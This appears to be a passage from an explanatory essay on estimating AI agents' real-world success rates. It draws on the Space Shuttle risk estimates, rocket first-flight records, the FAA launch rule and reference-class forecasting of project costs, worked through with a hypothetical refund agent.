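| The team picked the best of 20 versions | Expected excess falls from 7.5 points to 2.4 | Scoring the chosen version on fresh cases |
| Real requests are harder | None | Weighting results by the real mix of requests |
| Serious failures are rare | Upper bound falls from 1.5% to 0.15% | Fixed rules that block the worst actions |

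A larger test can make a team more confident in a wrong forecast. With 2,000 cases and the same 94% score, the refund team's margin of error would shrink from about three points to one. If 40% of real requests were hard, the agent would still succeed only 83% of the time.

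## How good were reliability estimates for other new systems?

Long before AI agents existed, engineers were estimating how often new machines would fail, and for some of those machines both the estimate and the outcome are on record. Most of these estimates were too optimistic, a few by a factor of a thousand or more. In the worst cases, officials had a record of how similar machines had performed and disregarded it. In others, the machine or the conditions changed after the estimate.

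### The Space Shuttle before Challenger

NASA flew the Space Shuttle from 1981 to 2011. On the 25th flight, in January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing the seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

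The Shuttle's final record was 133 successful missions and two losses, as Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The second loss was Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is 1 in 68, but that record is compatible with a constant risk anywhere between about 1 in 19 and 1 in 560. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list two more estimates from before Challenger, by the companies J. H. Wiggins and SERA, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

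| Who made the estimate | Estimated risk per flight | Losses to expect in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| J. H. Wiggins, 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Working engineers | About 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| SERA, 1983 | About 1 in 35 | 3.9 |
| Actual record | 1 in 68 | 2 |

Wiggins relied on engineering judgement. SERA took the same approach but made more use of data, and its estimate of the risk was about 30 to 300 times higher.

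Data on rocket failures were easy to find. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that the Shuttle used as boosters, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, since the count included the first flights of new rockets. He thought careful selection and inspection of parts might lower the rate to slightly below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so even that rate implied a risk of nearly 1 in 50 per flight from the boosters alone.

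NASA officials objected that the record came from rockets without crews. Because the Shuttle carried people, they wrote, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Jones describes a NASA safety study that was required because a Shuttle was to launch a probe containing plutonium. The study found a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40, but NASA then decided to assume a rate of 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the study had gathered failure data and then disregarded them, apparently on the sponsor's instructions.

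That looks like a deliberate choice of a convenient number, but Feynman thought the managers might have sincerely believed their estimates. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Jones summarises, expected to find misconduct behind the Challenger launch but concluded that the managers had followed their own rules and made a mistake. Each explanation could be true of different people. NASA also didn't have just one official figure. Its director of Shuttle operations later said the estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.

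Managers also drew too much comfort from earlier flights. On several missions, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters, but the seals had held. In one case the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a bridge's beam under its expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were also weak evidence of reliability. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 79% at the engineers' estimated failure rate of 1 in 100, and 50% at SERA's estimate of 1 in 35.

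The refund team could make the same mistake. Suppose its agent tries to pay the wrong account and a fixed rule blocks the payment. If the team logs the case as handled safely, it won't learn how often the agent makes this error or what would happen if the rule missed one.

### What a careful analysis would have missed

*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model and 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. It put the risk at 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for one of the last. If these figures are right, even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about eight times too low for the early flights. However, the figures come from a model. At a risk of 1 in 12, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been only 12%, so the early risk may have been somewhat lower.

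Benjamin and colleagues then asked how much of this risk a careful analyst could have foreseen. They removed from the model what NASA had learned from the two accidents, and found that the risk just before Challenger was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have shown. If the true risk was still about 1 in 12, that analysis would have given about 1 in 60. The managers' figure was more than 1,600 times lower than that, which a lack of hindsight can't explain. NASA's engineers knew about the problems that caused the two accidents. They knew that cold could make the seals fail and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the Shuttle, but they underestimated how likely these failures were, partly because earlier flights had gone well.

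Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell in steps after each accident made a cause obvious, but it could also rise. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More debris began hitting the Shuttle, and Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this raised the total risk by about 80%. An estimate made before that change could have been accurate at the time and badly wrong a year later. A team that updates its agent every week makes far more changes than NASA did, so its estimate can go out of date much faster.

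Estimates of the Shuttle's reliability were still too optimistic after the Challenger disaster. NASA studies put the risk at 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998, five years before the loss of Columbia. The 1998 study did not model how the Shuttle's main parts affected one another. After Columbia, estimates ranged from 1 in 61 to 1 in 90.

### The Shuttle's software

Feynman thought much better of the flight software than of the boosters. After the programmers had checked their own work, a separate group tested the software as a suspicious customer would and treated any error as serious. Feynman reported that this group had found only about six unexpected errors.

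*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015), a retrospective by an engineer who had worked on the shuttle's flight software, reports that the software still contained over 300 errors at the time of the Challenger accident. Engineers found them over the next 25 years. A few could have killed a crew in rare circumstances. One, present since the first flight, could have cut off fuel to the steering jets if an emergency changed course within a particular second and a half. After NASA resumed flights, engineers found no more potentially fatal errors in software that had already flown.

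Feynman's confidence in the software was still largely justified, since no Shuttle was lost to a software fault. NASA estimated in hindsight that the risk from software was 1 in 600 for the first flight, a small part of the total risk of 1 in 12, and that the software risk later fell to 1 in 4,400. You can infer little about the failure rate from a count of hidden bugs unless you also know how often the conditions that trigger them occur.

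The software is the part of the Shuttle most like an agent, because NASA kept changing it. In August 1984, hours before a planned launch, a hardware test revealed a fault in the timing of the commands that released the boosters and the fuel tank. The fault had a 1 in 6 chance of occurring on that flight, so NASA delayed the launch by two days to fix it. It came from the accumulation of changes since the first flight, rather than from any single change. An agent's team can write a fix just as quickly, but could miss a fault of this kind if it tests only the part it changed.

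### First flights of new rockets

New rockets give a larger sample than a single programme like the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues compiled the records of 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Five of the 19 first launches failed. Fifteen of the systems launched at least five times, and 28% of their first five launches failed (21 of 75), compared with 7% of all launches by all 19 systems. This is partly because reliable rockets stay in service longer and so account for more launches. But individual systems also improved. The Soviet family that includes Soyuz failed on three of its first five launches and on 5.6% of its 1,573 launches overall.

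These records do not include the builders' expectations, but Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, report that new rockets have failed far more often on early flights than formal risk models predicted. The models combine the failure rates of components and usually describe a mature rocket, whose design flaws have been found in flight and fixed. They leave out or underestimate design errors, faulty installation and problems that appear only when the whole rocket flies. A first flight can be about ten times as risky as a flight of the same rocket once mature. The predicted failure rates may therefore have been accurate for mature rockets but too low for first launches.

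People cause many of the failures that component models miss. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, describes a Titan rocket that left a military satellite in a useless orbit in 1999. Somebody had typed a zero instead of a one in a constant in the flight software. The tests used default values instead of the ones loaded for the flight, so they could not catch the error. A team that tests an agent with a sample policy file and launches it with the company's real one could miss an error in the real file the same way.

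Williams and colleagues built a method in which experts score a rocket programme on human causes of failure, such as too little testing of the whole system. For the Titan IV with a Centaur upper stage, the method gave a failure rate of 4.46%, compared with an actual rate of 6.67%. This is much closer than the Shuttle estimates, but they scored the programme after it had ended, and their scores for individual causes differed considerably from the real causes.

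Cross and Vesely used flight records instead. They counted the first two flights of new American rockets between 1980 and 2017, including major modifications of old ones, and left out developers with fewer than five successful launches. Of 151 flights, 15 failed, or about 1 in 10. They also calculated failure rates for individual parts so that they could adjust the estimate for a particular design. Upper-stage engines, for example, had failed three times in 148 uses. They estimated a 13.4% chance that at least one part of a hypothetical rocket with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid boosters would fail on its first flight.

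Their estimate then falls quickly if the flights succeed:

| Successful flights so far | Estimated chance that the next flight fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13.4% |
| 1 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 1.3% |

These figures closely follow the formula 0.148/(1.1 + n), where n is the number of successful flights, so the historical average gets about as much weight as one flight of the new rocket. That could be reasonable if most new rockets are very good and a few are very bad, because one success would then make it much less likely that the new rocket is a bad one. But the same table would have put the Shuttle's risk at about 1 in 75 after ten safe flights, when Hamlin estimated that it had barely improved from 1 in 12. Benjamin and colleagues found that risk typically took about 40 flights to halve for the rockets they studied.

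Cross and Vesely also let a developer claim credit for good engineering before the first flight. In their example, using proven boosters and upper-stage engines lowers the estimate from 13.4% to about 9%. A developer who claimed to have found and fixed every hidden defect could lower it to 1.3%. They ask for a written justification of any credit, but its size is a matter of judgement, so an optimistic developer could claim enough to cancel the correction based on the record.

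An agent's team can run the complete agent thousands of times before deployment, while rocket builders can rarely afford to test the whole rocket in flight. Faults that appear only when all the parts work together should therefore surprise the agent's team less, as long as its tests include the real tools and data.

### The US rule for new rockets

American law doesn't leave the choice of evidence entirely to the rocket's developer. To get a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a company generally has to estimate the probability that its rocket will fail, as part of calculating the danger to people on the ground. Section 450.131 of the federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, sets out how:

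1. The company counts the flights its rocket, or the stage in question, has already made. A flight starts at lift-off, so an explosion during fuelling doesn't count as one.
2. If there have been fewer than two flights, the estimate must account for the outcomes of all previous flights of vehicles "developed and launched or reentered in similar circumstances". The company therefore has to include other companies' failures as well as their successes.
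3. The company applies the rule's definition of failure. A flight fails if the rocket doesn't complete any phase of normal flight, or if something abnormal happens that could send a stage or debris outside its normal path, on that mission or a similar future one. A near miss can therefore count as a failure.
4. The company divides the total probability among the phases of flight and the ways the rocket could fail. This division must fit the record of similar vehicles and the company's own data, which may include component tests, the extent of whole-system testing and the team's experience.
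5. The company submits its method and results to the FAA. Once the rocket has flown twice, the estimate must account for all its own flights in a statistically valid way, including any anomalies.

Suppose a company's engineers calculate a 2% chance of failure for a rocket that has never flown. The company finds 40 first flights of comparable rockets, of which 10 failed. The rule doesn't require the company to file 25%, but if it filed 2%, it would have to account for those 10 failures. If six of them happened while the first stage was burning, the company would start by assigning 15 of the 25 percentage points to that phase. Good engine tests might justify moving some of that risk to other phases, but they are a weak basis for lowering the total, because the rule mentions such tests only as a way to divide it up.

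A new rocket's estimated failure rate depends heavily on which rockets count as similar. A company could cite the 10% failure rate that Cross and Vesely found among experienced developers, or the 26% of first launches that failed in the older and more varied sample. The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance on the rule, gives an example of how to check whether differences between groups of vehicles are statistically significant. The guidance isn't binding, and companies can propose other methods. The agency invited comments on it in August 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Rockets Beware* (2025). Deciding which past systems resemble a new AI agent is at least as hard as deciding which rockets are similar.

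### Reactors, army equipment and hospital software

Nuclear power is a rare case in which a detailed published estimate was followed by decades of operation. The Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern risk analysis of its kind, estimated that an American commercial reactor would suffer a core meltdown once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin and colleagues write that by the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one every 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right for all reactors, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4%.

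But the study was about American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere, so part of the difference may come from applying the estimate to other designs and operators. The study did miss a problem in the American accident, at Three Mile Island, where operators lacked the instruments to diagnose what was wrong. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the early risk could have been ten times the estimate, because two accidents occurred in the first 4,000 reactor-years. That figure is less reliable, since stopping the count soon after an accident makes the rate look higher.

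Army equipment can become much more reliable after its users first receive it. Benjamin and colleagues report that initial failure rates for helicopters, missiles, navigation systems and radar were up to six times as high as mature ones. Some of that improvement came from better technology rather than from fixing faults the builders had overlooked. The data also don't include the builders' forecasts, so they can't show whether anyone was too optimistic. But because reliability can change this much over time, a forecast needs a date. The refund team might be right to expect 94% success after six months of fixes but far too optimistic if it promised that rate for the first week.

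The hospital software described earlier is more like an agent, because the program stayed the same while the patients and hospitals changed. Outside researchers measured a lower score for Epic's sepsis model, which is good evidence that a published score may not hold under new conditions, but not that the model's developers were optimistic.

### Systems that beat their estimates

Some estimates were too pessimistic. According to Jones, a NASA risk analysis during the Apollo Moon programme put the chance of success at less than 5%. Another prediction was that 30 astronauts would die before three returned safely. Three astronauts died in a fire on the launch pad, but Apollo reached the Moon on schedule and lost nobody in space.

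The forecast may have been wrong from the start, or fear of a failure may have helped NASA prevent one. Jones credits Apollo's success to an early awareness of the danger, which led to cautious designs and great attention to detail. NASA's administrator worried that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the risk analysis. Apollo's success then seemed to show that such calculations were too pessimistic, and Jones argues that this led NASA to design the Shuttle without knowing how dangerous it was.

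The Shuttle's main engines may also have done better than one estimate of their reliability. An independent engineer advising NASA told Feynman's investigation that the chance of failure was 1 or 2 in 100. If that meant the chance of losing a Shuttle on each flight, the engines should have caused between one and three losses in 135 flights. They caused none. The chance of that was 26% if the risk was 1 in 100 and 7% if it was 2 in 100. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre had estimated 1 in 300, the engines' manufacturer 1 in 10,000 and NASA's managers 1 in 100,000. We can't tell from the flight record which of these three was closest, because 135 flights without an engine disaster would be unsurprising under any of them.

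## How does reference-class forecasting correct an estimate?

The American rule for new rockets requires a company to account for the record of similar vehicles, but it doesn't set how far that record should move the company's estimate. Reference-class forecasting calculates this adjustment. Kahneman and Tversky's version moves a forecast part of the way towards the average of similar cases. Bent Flyvbjerg later developed a version for public works that adds a margin based on past overruns.

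### Kahneman and Tversky's five steps

Kahneman and Tversky thought that people usually predict by matching. An editor who finds a manuscript more impressive than 95% of similar books will predict that its sales will also be in the top 5%. That would be sensible only if impressions predicted sales perfectly. If they predicted nothing, the best forecast for every book would be the average sales of its type. Most forecasts should fall somewhere in between, and the five steps work out where:

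1. The forecaster chooses a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated. For the refund agent, this might be other customer-service agents.
2. The forecaster finds the average outcome in the class and how widely outcomes vary. Suppose these agents succeeded on 80% of requests on average, and nine in ten of them succeeded on between 70% and 90%.
3. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The refund team's is 94%.
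4. The forecaster judges how well such estimates predict outcomes. The measure is r, the correlation between forecasts and results, which is 0 if the forecasts are useless and 1 if they predict perfectly. Suppose it is 0.5.
5. The forecaster moves the estimate towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

80% + 0.5 × (94% − 80%) = 87%

The team would keep its 94% if r were 1 and forecast 80% if r were 0. Kahneman and Tversky wanted an analyst to explain the result to the expert, who could then accept it, keep the original estimate or choose something in between. A team set on 94% can therefore ignore the correction. Kahneman and Tversky also acknowledged that nobody had evaluated the procedure systematically.

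### Measuring r

A company that has kept its old forecasts can calculate r from them. Suppose the retailer has launched five earlier agents:

| Agent | Forecast | Field success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% |
| B | 84% | 72% |
| C | 88% | 84% |
| D | 92% | 76% |
| E | 96% | 88% |
| Average | 88% | 80% |

For each agent, the company multiplies the forecast's difference from the average forecast by the result's difference from the average result. These products add up to 80. The squared differences add up to 160 for the forecasts and 160 for the results, so r is 80/√(160 × 160), or 0.5.

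Five agents are far too few to estimate the correlation reliably, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to nearly 1. If 50 agents gave the same correlation, the range would be about 0.26 to 0.68, which would put the corrected estimate between 84% and 90%.

Where there are no records, Kahneman and Tversky suggested asking the expert how often they could pick the better of two cases. If the answer is a proportion p, then 2p − 1 is a rough substitute for the correlation r. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and the publisher expects to rank pairs of books correctly 80% of the time. The substitute for r is then 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 8,800 copies. This shortcut tends to correct too much. If forecasts and sales followed normal distributions, ranking 80% of pairs correctly would imply an r of about 0.81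 and a forecast of about 10,500. But experts may overrate their ability to rank cases, which would make the correction too small, because outcomes look more predictable in hindsight and people remember the times when a strong first impression proved right.

### Optimism that the formula leaves in place

The retailer's forecasts averaged 88%, and its results averaged 80%. Applying the formula to all five forecasts would lower their average to 84%, which is still four points too high. The formula is designed for forecasts that are too extreme, so when a company's forecasts are also too high on average, an r of 0.5 removes only half of that bias.

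A company with records can remove the rest by measuring the new forecast's distance from the company's average forecast instead of from the class average. For the refund agent, this gives 80% + 0.5 × (94% − 88%) = 83%. This calculation works because the retailer's forecasts and results vary by the same amount. If they didn't, the company would have to multiply r by the standard deviation of the results divided by that of the forecasts.

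Kahneman and Tversky also proposed a check that can reveal this bias without old forecasts. The expert estimates what share of the class would have looked more promising than the present case, and what share had a better outcome than the one forecast. If results in the refund agent's class are normally distributed, only about 1% of comparable agents did better than 94%. If the team thinks one in five looked more promising before launch, its 94% forecast is higher than its own impression of the agent implies. A forecast that matched that impression would be about 85%, where the top fifth of the class begins, and correcting that figure with the formula also gives about 83%.

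The range around the estimate stays wide. Under the usual statistical assumptions, the range for one case is √(1 − r²) times as wide as the range for the class. Nine in ten agents in the class fell within a 20-point range, so with an r of 0.5, the range for the refund agent is about 17 points wide, or roughly 74% to 92%.

### Reading off an uplift

Flyvbjerg's version calculates how much money to add to a budget. A planner collects the cost overruns of similar finished projects, expressed as percentages, and sorts them from lowest to highest. Whoever is paying decides what chance of exceeding the budget is acceptable. If they accept a 20% chance, the planner finds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within and adds that percentage, called the uplift, to the estimate.

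*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020) calculates uplifts for Britain's Department for Transport. The uplifts apply to estimates that planners make just before the final decision to build, excluding any allowance for risk. The average overruns exclude the lowest and highest 5% of projects.

| Type of project | Past projects | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance | Average overrun |
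|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 355 | 19% | 60% | 30% |
| Roads | 977 | 16% | 47% | 22% |
| Buildings | 149 | 13% | 84% | 44% |
| IT | 5,303 | 0% | 50% | 42% |

A railway estimated to cost £100 million would need a budget of £119 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £160 million for an 80% chance. At the earliest planning stage, the 80% figure rises to £221 million but the even-chance figure stays at £119 million, so estimating that early mainly adds a risk of very large overruns.

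*From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes the first practical use of the method. In 2004, consultants reviewed a planned tram line in Edinburgh with an estimated cost of £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. They calculated that the project needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They also warned that these figures were probably too low, because the uplifts were meant for projects closer to construction. The trams opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of about £628 million in 2004 prices.

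The 40% rail uplift those consultants used for a 50% chance of staying within budget came from only 46 projects. With 355 projects, it fell to 19%, while the uplift for an 80% chance rose only from 57% to 60%. A small set of records can evidently give a poor idea of the typical project.

The uplift method applies the same percentage to every project in a class, however good the planners' reasons for expecting to do better. Kahneman and Tversky's formula gives those reasons some weight through r. An agent's developers could use the uplift method by looking at how far earlier agents' success rates fell between testing and the field, then lowering their own forecast by a drop that eight in ten of those agents did not exceed.

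### British projects after the uplifts

The British Treasury adopted the method in 2003 in the Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, reports that the requirement covered Treasury projects above £40 million and transport projects above £5 million. Park examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the change and finished before 2019. Their costs exceeded their budgets by 5% on average. An earlier study for the Treasury, covering 50 large public projects of various kinds, had found an average overrun of 38%.

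Much of that fall could come from larger budgets rather than better planning. Suppose a project estimated at £100 million costs £138 million. If the government had added 31% to the estimate in advance, it would have exceeded its budget by 5% instead of 38%. The government would have known roughly what it would pay, but it would not have saved any money. Park also left out cancelled projects and any cost increases that came before the design was complete.

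The costs of individual projects in Park's data remained hard to predict. One project cost 58% less than budgeted and another 176% more, and the standard deviation was 40 percentage points. The budgets were meant to give each project an even chance of staying within them, and 62% of the projects did. With only 39 projects, a true chance of 50% would put at least that many within budget about one time in ten, so the uplifts may have been about right or slightly too generous.

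Park compared these with 68 American projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer combines thousands of random outcomes for a project's parts. The American budgets were supposed to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% of the projects stayed within them. That shortfall is too large to attribute to chance, but it is weaker evidence that the forecasting method made the difference, because the two countries also manage and pay for projects differently.

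A larger budget can itself raise costs if managers spend whatever they have. An uplift would then look accurate partly because projects had spent the extra money. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), describes a proposal by Flyvbjerg and others to restrict managers' access to the extra money and release it only when a real problem arises. A lower forecast of an agent's reliability could similarly reduce its developers' effort. If their company accepts in advance that 17% of requests will fail, they may stop fixing faults once the agent succeeds on 83%.

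Planners can also lower their estimates to offset a correction they expect. If reviewers always add 40%, a planner who wants a budget of £100 million can submit an estimate of £71 million. Likewise, if reviewers pull every forecast halfway towards 80%, a team that privately expects 80% can get 87% onto the launch proposal by claiming 94%. An r measured from older, less inflated forecasts would then be too high.

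Flyvbjerg thought reference-class forecasting had little potential where deliberate distortion was the main problem. Kahneman told Park that it should help there too if an independent body did the checking, because the method relies on past results rather than the planner's word. Park considers the British results evidence for Kahneman's view. The results are encouraging, but Park couldn't observe what the planners privately believed, so we don't know how much deliberate distortion there was to correct.

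The Green Book also allows a smaller uplift for projects that manage their risks well. Cantarelli and colleagues point out that nobody has established how large a reduction a given amount of risk management justifies. An optimistic planner could use this allowance to cancel most of the correction.

### Tests against other methods

Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared reference-class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which updates a forecast by comparing the work done so far with the money spent. Reference-class forecasting was the most accurate of the three for both cost and time. Later reviews disagree about whether the data came from 56 construction projects, as Oxford Global Projects reports, or from only one, as Cantarelli and colleagues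 report. In a 2017 study of 23 projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke combined earned value management with reference-class data, and their forecasts were 13.9% more accurate for time and 22.2% more accurate for cost than the best standard version of earned value management.

In a comparison that Oxford Global Projects summarises, Sydney Water used past records to estimate the risks in each part of 11 projects. Final contract costs averaged 3.5% below the estimates, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. For 30 projects with conventional estimates, final costs averaged 5.2% above the estimates, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. The forecasts based on past records were more precise as well as less optimistic, perhaps because they considered each project's parts instead of applying one percentage to the whole. With only 11 projects, though, the company's choice of projects could explain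 some of the improvement.

The method's advantage seems to shrink as planners learn more about a project. In *Efficacy of Estimation Methods in Forecasting Building Projects' Costs*, Bayram and Al-Jibouri (2016) used records of Turkish public buildings to forecast costs for 104 others they had set aside. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, reference-class forecasting generally did best when it started from a rough estimate based on floor area. Simple regression and a type of neural network did better once there was a detailed design. Agent developers may similarly gain most from the outside view before they have much test data of their own.

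Some studies found no benefit from reference-class forecasting. In Iceland, road planners' estimates were already accurate enough that one researcher saw no clear reason to change them. Themsen (2019, *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*) followed the budgeting of a large Danish rail-signalling project and found that the method did not produce accurate estimates. Themsen argues that bias is unavoidable in cost estimation, so trying to remove it is futile. One project can't establish that, but this one shows that officials still have to make judgements when they apply the method.

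### IT projects and extreme overruns

The typical IT project in Oxford Global Projects' data finished on budget, yet the average overrun was 42%. Only about four in ten went over budget, and 80% finished no more than 50% over. For the average to reach 42%, the projects between the 80th and 95th percentiles must have averaged overruns of more than 150%. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a study by Flyvbjerg and others that put the mean overrun for IT projects at 73%.

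An uplift of 42% would therefore be more than most IT projects need and far too little for the worst ones. The right figure depends on who is budgeting. A manager with one project might want the median or the 80th percentile. A government with hundreds of projects needs the average, because it also pays for the extreme cases. If it budgeted for the median overrun of zero, most projects would stay within budget, but their total cost would far exceed the total budget.

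These overruns in the cost of building software don't show how often the software fails in use. Failure rates are also less prone to extreme values, since an agent can't fail on more than 100% of its tasks. But the financial losses from those failures can be as uneven as IT overruns. If one refund agent in 50 has a fault that sends thousands of wrong payments, the median loss in its reference class will look small, and the average will depend almost entirely on that agent.

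### Which project will fail

An uplift raises every budget in a class by the same percentage, so it can't distinguish the projects that will go badly wrong from those that will go well. Kahneman and Tversky accepted a similar limit in their formula, which rarely predicts an exceptional outcome. They defended this limit by arguing that a forecaster who tries to spot a few exceptional cases will wrongly pick out many ordinary ones.

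Reference-class forecasting can lead to bad decisions when it determines which projects go ahead. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The method would have stopped some dams whose costs exceeded their benefits, but it would also have rejected some that were worth building. Overall, it would not have improved the projects' economic performance. A company that launches only agents with a corrected forecast above 85% could likewise reject good agents because others in their class did badly.

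A narrower reference class can help distinguish between cases. *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations* (Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, 2021) tested this on 52 projects. Forecasts became more accurate when the past projects shared more characteristics with the new one, but each extra characteristic left fewer projects in the class and made the results less reliable. Oxford Global Projects considers a class of fewer than 20 projects too small, and few companies have launched 20 similar agents.

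## Which past cases should a new agent be compared with?

The refund team is unlikely to find 20 past agents that closely match its own, so it has to choose between a few close matches and a larger number of loose ones. Its agent belongs to many groups, and each group has its own failure rate. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class, and John Venn had described it in 1876. Venn's example was John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with tuberculosis. His estimated chance of living to sixty-one depends on whether we group him with Englishmen, men of fifty or people with tuberculosis.

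American courts faced the same problem with Charles Shonubi, a heroin smuggler caught at a New York airport in 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. Prosecutors offered evidence of how much other Nigerian smugglers were carrying when caught at the same airport. This gave them plenty of cases, but it isn't obvious why nationality and airport were the right features to match. These cases also included only smugglers who were caught, who may have carried more or less than those who weren't.

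### Four classes for one agent

Suppose the retailer's five earlier agents include the previous version of the refund agent, which succeeded on 84% of requests. The other four did different jobs and averaged 79%. A trade group shares results for 36 refund agents at other firms, which averaged 76%. The team could also look up statistics on business AI projects in general, which cover thousands of companies.

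A class average can mislead the team in two ways. The whole class may differ from the new agent, as it would if other firms had stricter refund policies. Call the typical size of this difference the mismatch, b. The average also depends on luck when there are few cases. That error is typically s/√n, where n is the number of cases and s is their standard deviation. Together they give:

typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

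In this example s is 4 points for successive versions of the same agent and 6 points for the other agents.

| Class | Cases | Average success rate | Mismatch | Error from luck | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version, same job | 1 | 84% | 2 points | 4 points | 4.5 points |
| Same team's other agents | 4 | 79% | 4 points | 3 points | 5.0 points |
| Other firms' refund agents | 36 | 76% | 5 points | 1 point | 5.1 points |
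| All business AI projects | Thousands | Not measured | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Collecting more cases reduces only the error from luck. If the trade group collected 3,600 agents instead of 36, the typical error for that class would fall from 5.1 points to 5.0.

The three classes with a success rate are about equally informative, so the team should combine them. Weighting each by one over its squared error gives an estimate of 80%. A plain average also gives 80% after rounding, so the exact weights matter little here. The calculation assumes that the three errors are independent, but a new consumer law, for example, could make all three averages out of date at once. The team could then use the 80% as the class average in Kahneman and Tversky's formula.

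The mismatch figures are a matter of judgement, so an optimistic team could call every class with bad results a poor match. Choosing the classes before looking at their results would make this harder. The philosopher James Franklin has argued that a feature matters to the choice only if the outcome varies with it. By that standard, the type of business matters for agents, since Claude Opus 5 did much better on retail tasks than on travel bookings in the study by Li and colleagues. The team can also check how well each class would have predicted the results of the team's earlier agents.

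### The figures people quote

Statistics on business AI projects are the easiest to find, but they count projects or companies rather than tasks. The best known, that 95% of AI pilots fail, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report by NANDA, an MIT Media Lab initiative that develops protocols for AI agents. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) described the finding as 95% of pilots producing no discernible savings or profit.

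Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who went through the report in February 2026, found that the 95% was a share of all the organisations surveyed. Of these, 60% had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one into production. The 95% therefore includes the 80% that ran no pilot, and about a quarter of those that did run one succeeded. To count as a success, a tool needed a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months, so a tool that did its job well and broke even would have counted as a failure.

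The corrected success rate of 25% is hardly more reliable. Wiblin traces the 5% to 52 interviews, so only two or three companies had succeeded. If three of the ten companies with pilots succeeded, the true success rate for pilots could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Kahn also quotes figures from the report that don't fit a 95% failure rate for pilots. Tools that companies bought succeeded 67% of the time, and tools they built themselves succeeded a third as often, or about 22%. No mix of the two could have an overall success rate of 5%, so these figures must use a different definition of success or a different set of companies.

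Wiblin notes that all four authors were developing or selling the kind of agent technology that the report recommends. Kahn saw no sign that NANDA had skewed the results, but thought it might have an incentive to say that current methods weren't working. In any case, the survey attributed slow progress mainly to organisations' unwillingness to adopt new tools, which gives a developer little evidence about how often an agent makes mistakes.

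The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The forecast period has a year left, and Gartner didn't explain in its announcement how it reached the figure. It did cite a poll of 3,412 people at a webinar, but it had asked them how much their organisations had invested in agents, not whether they had cancelled any projects.

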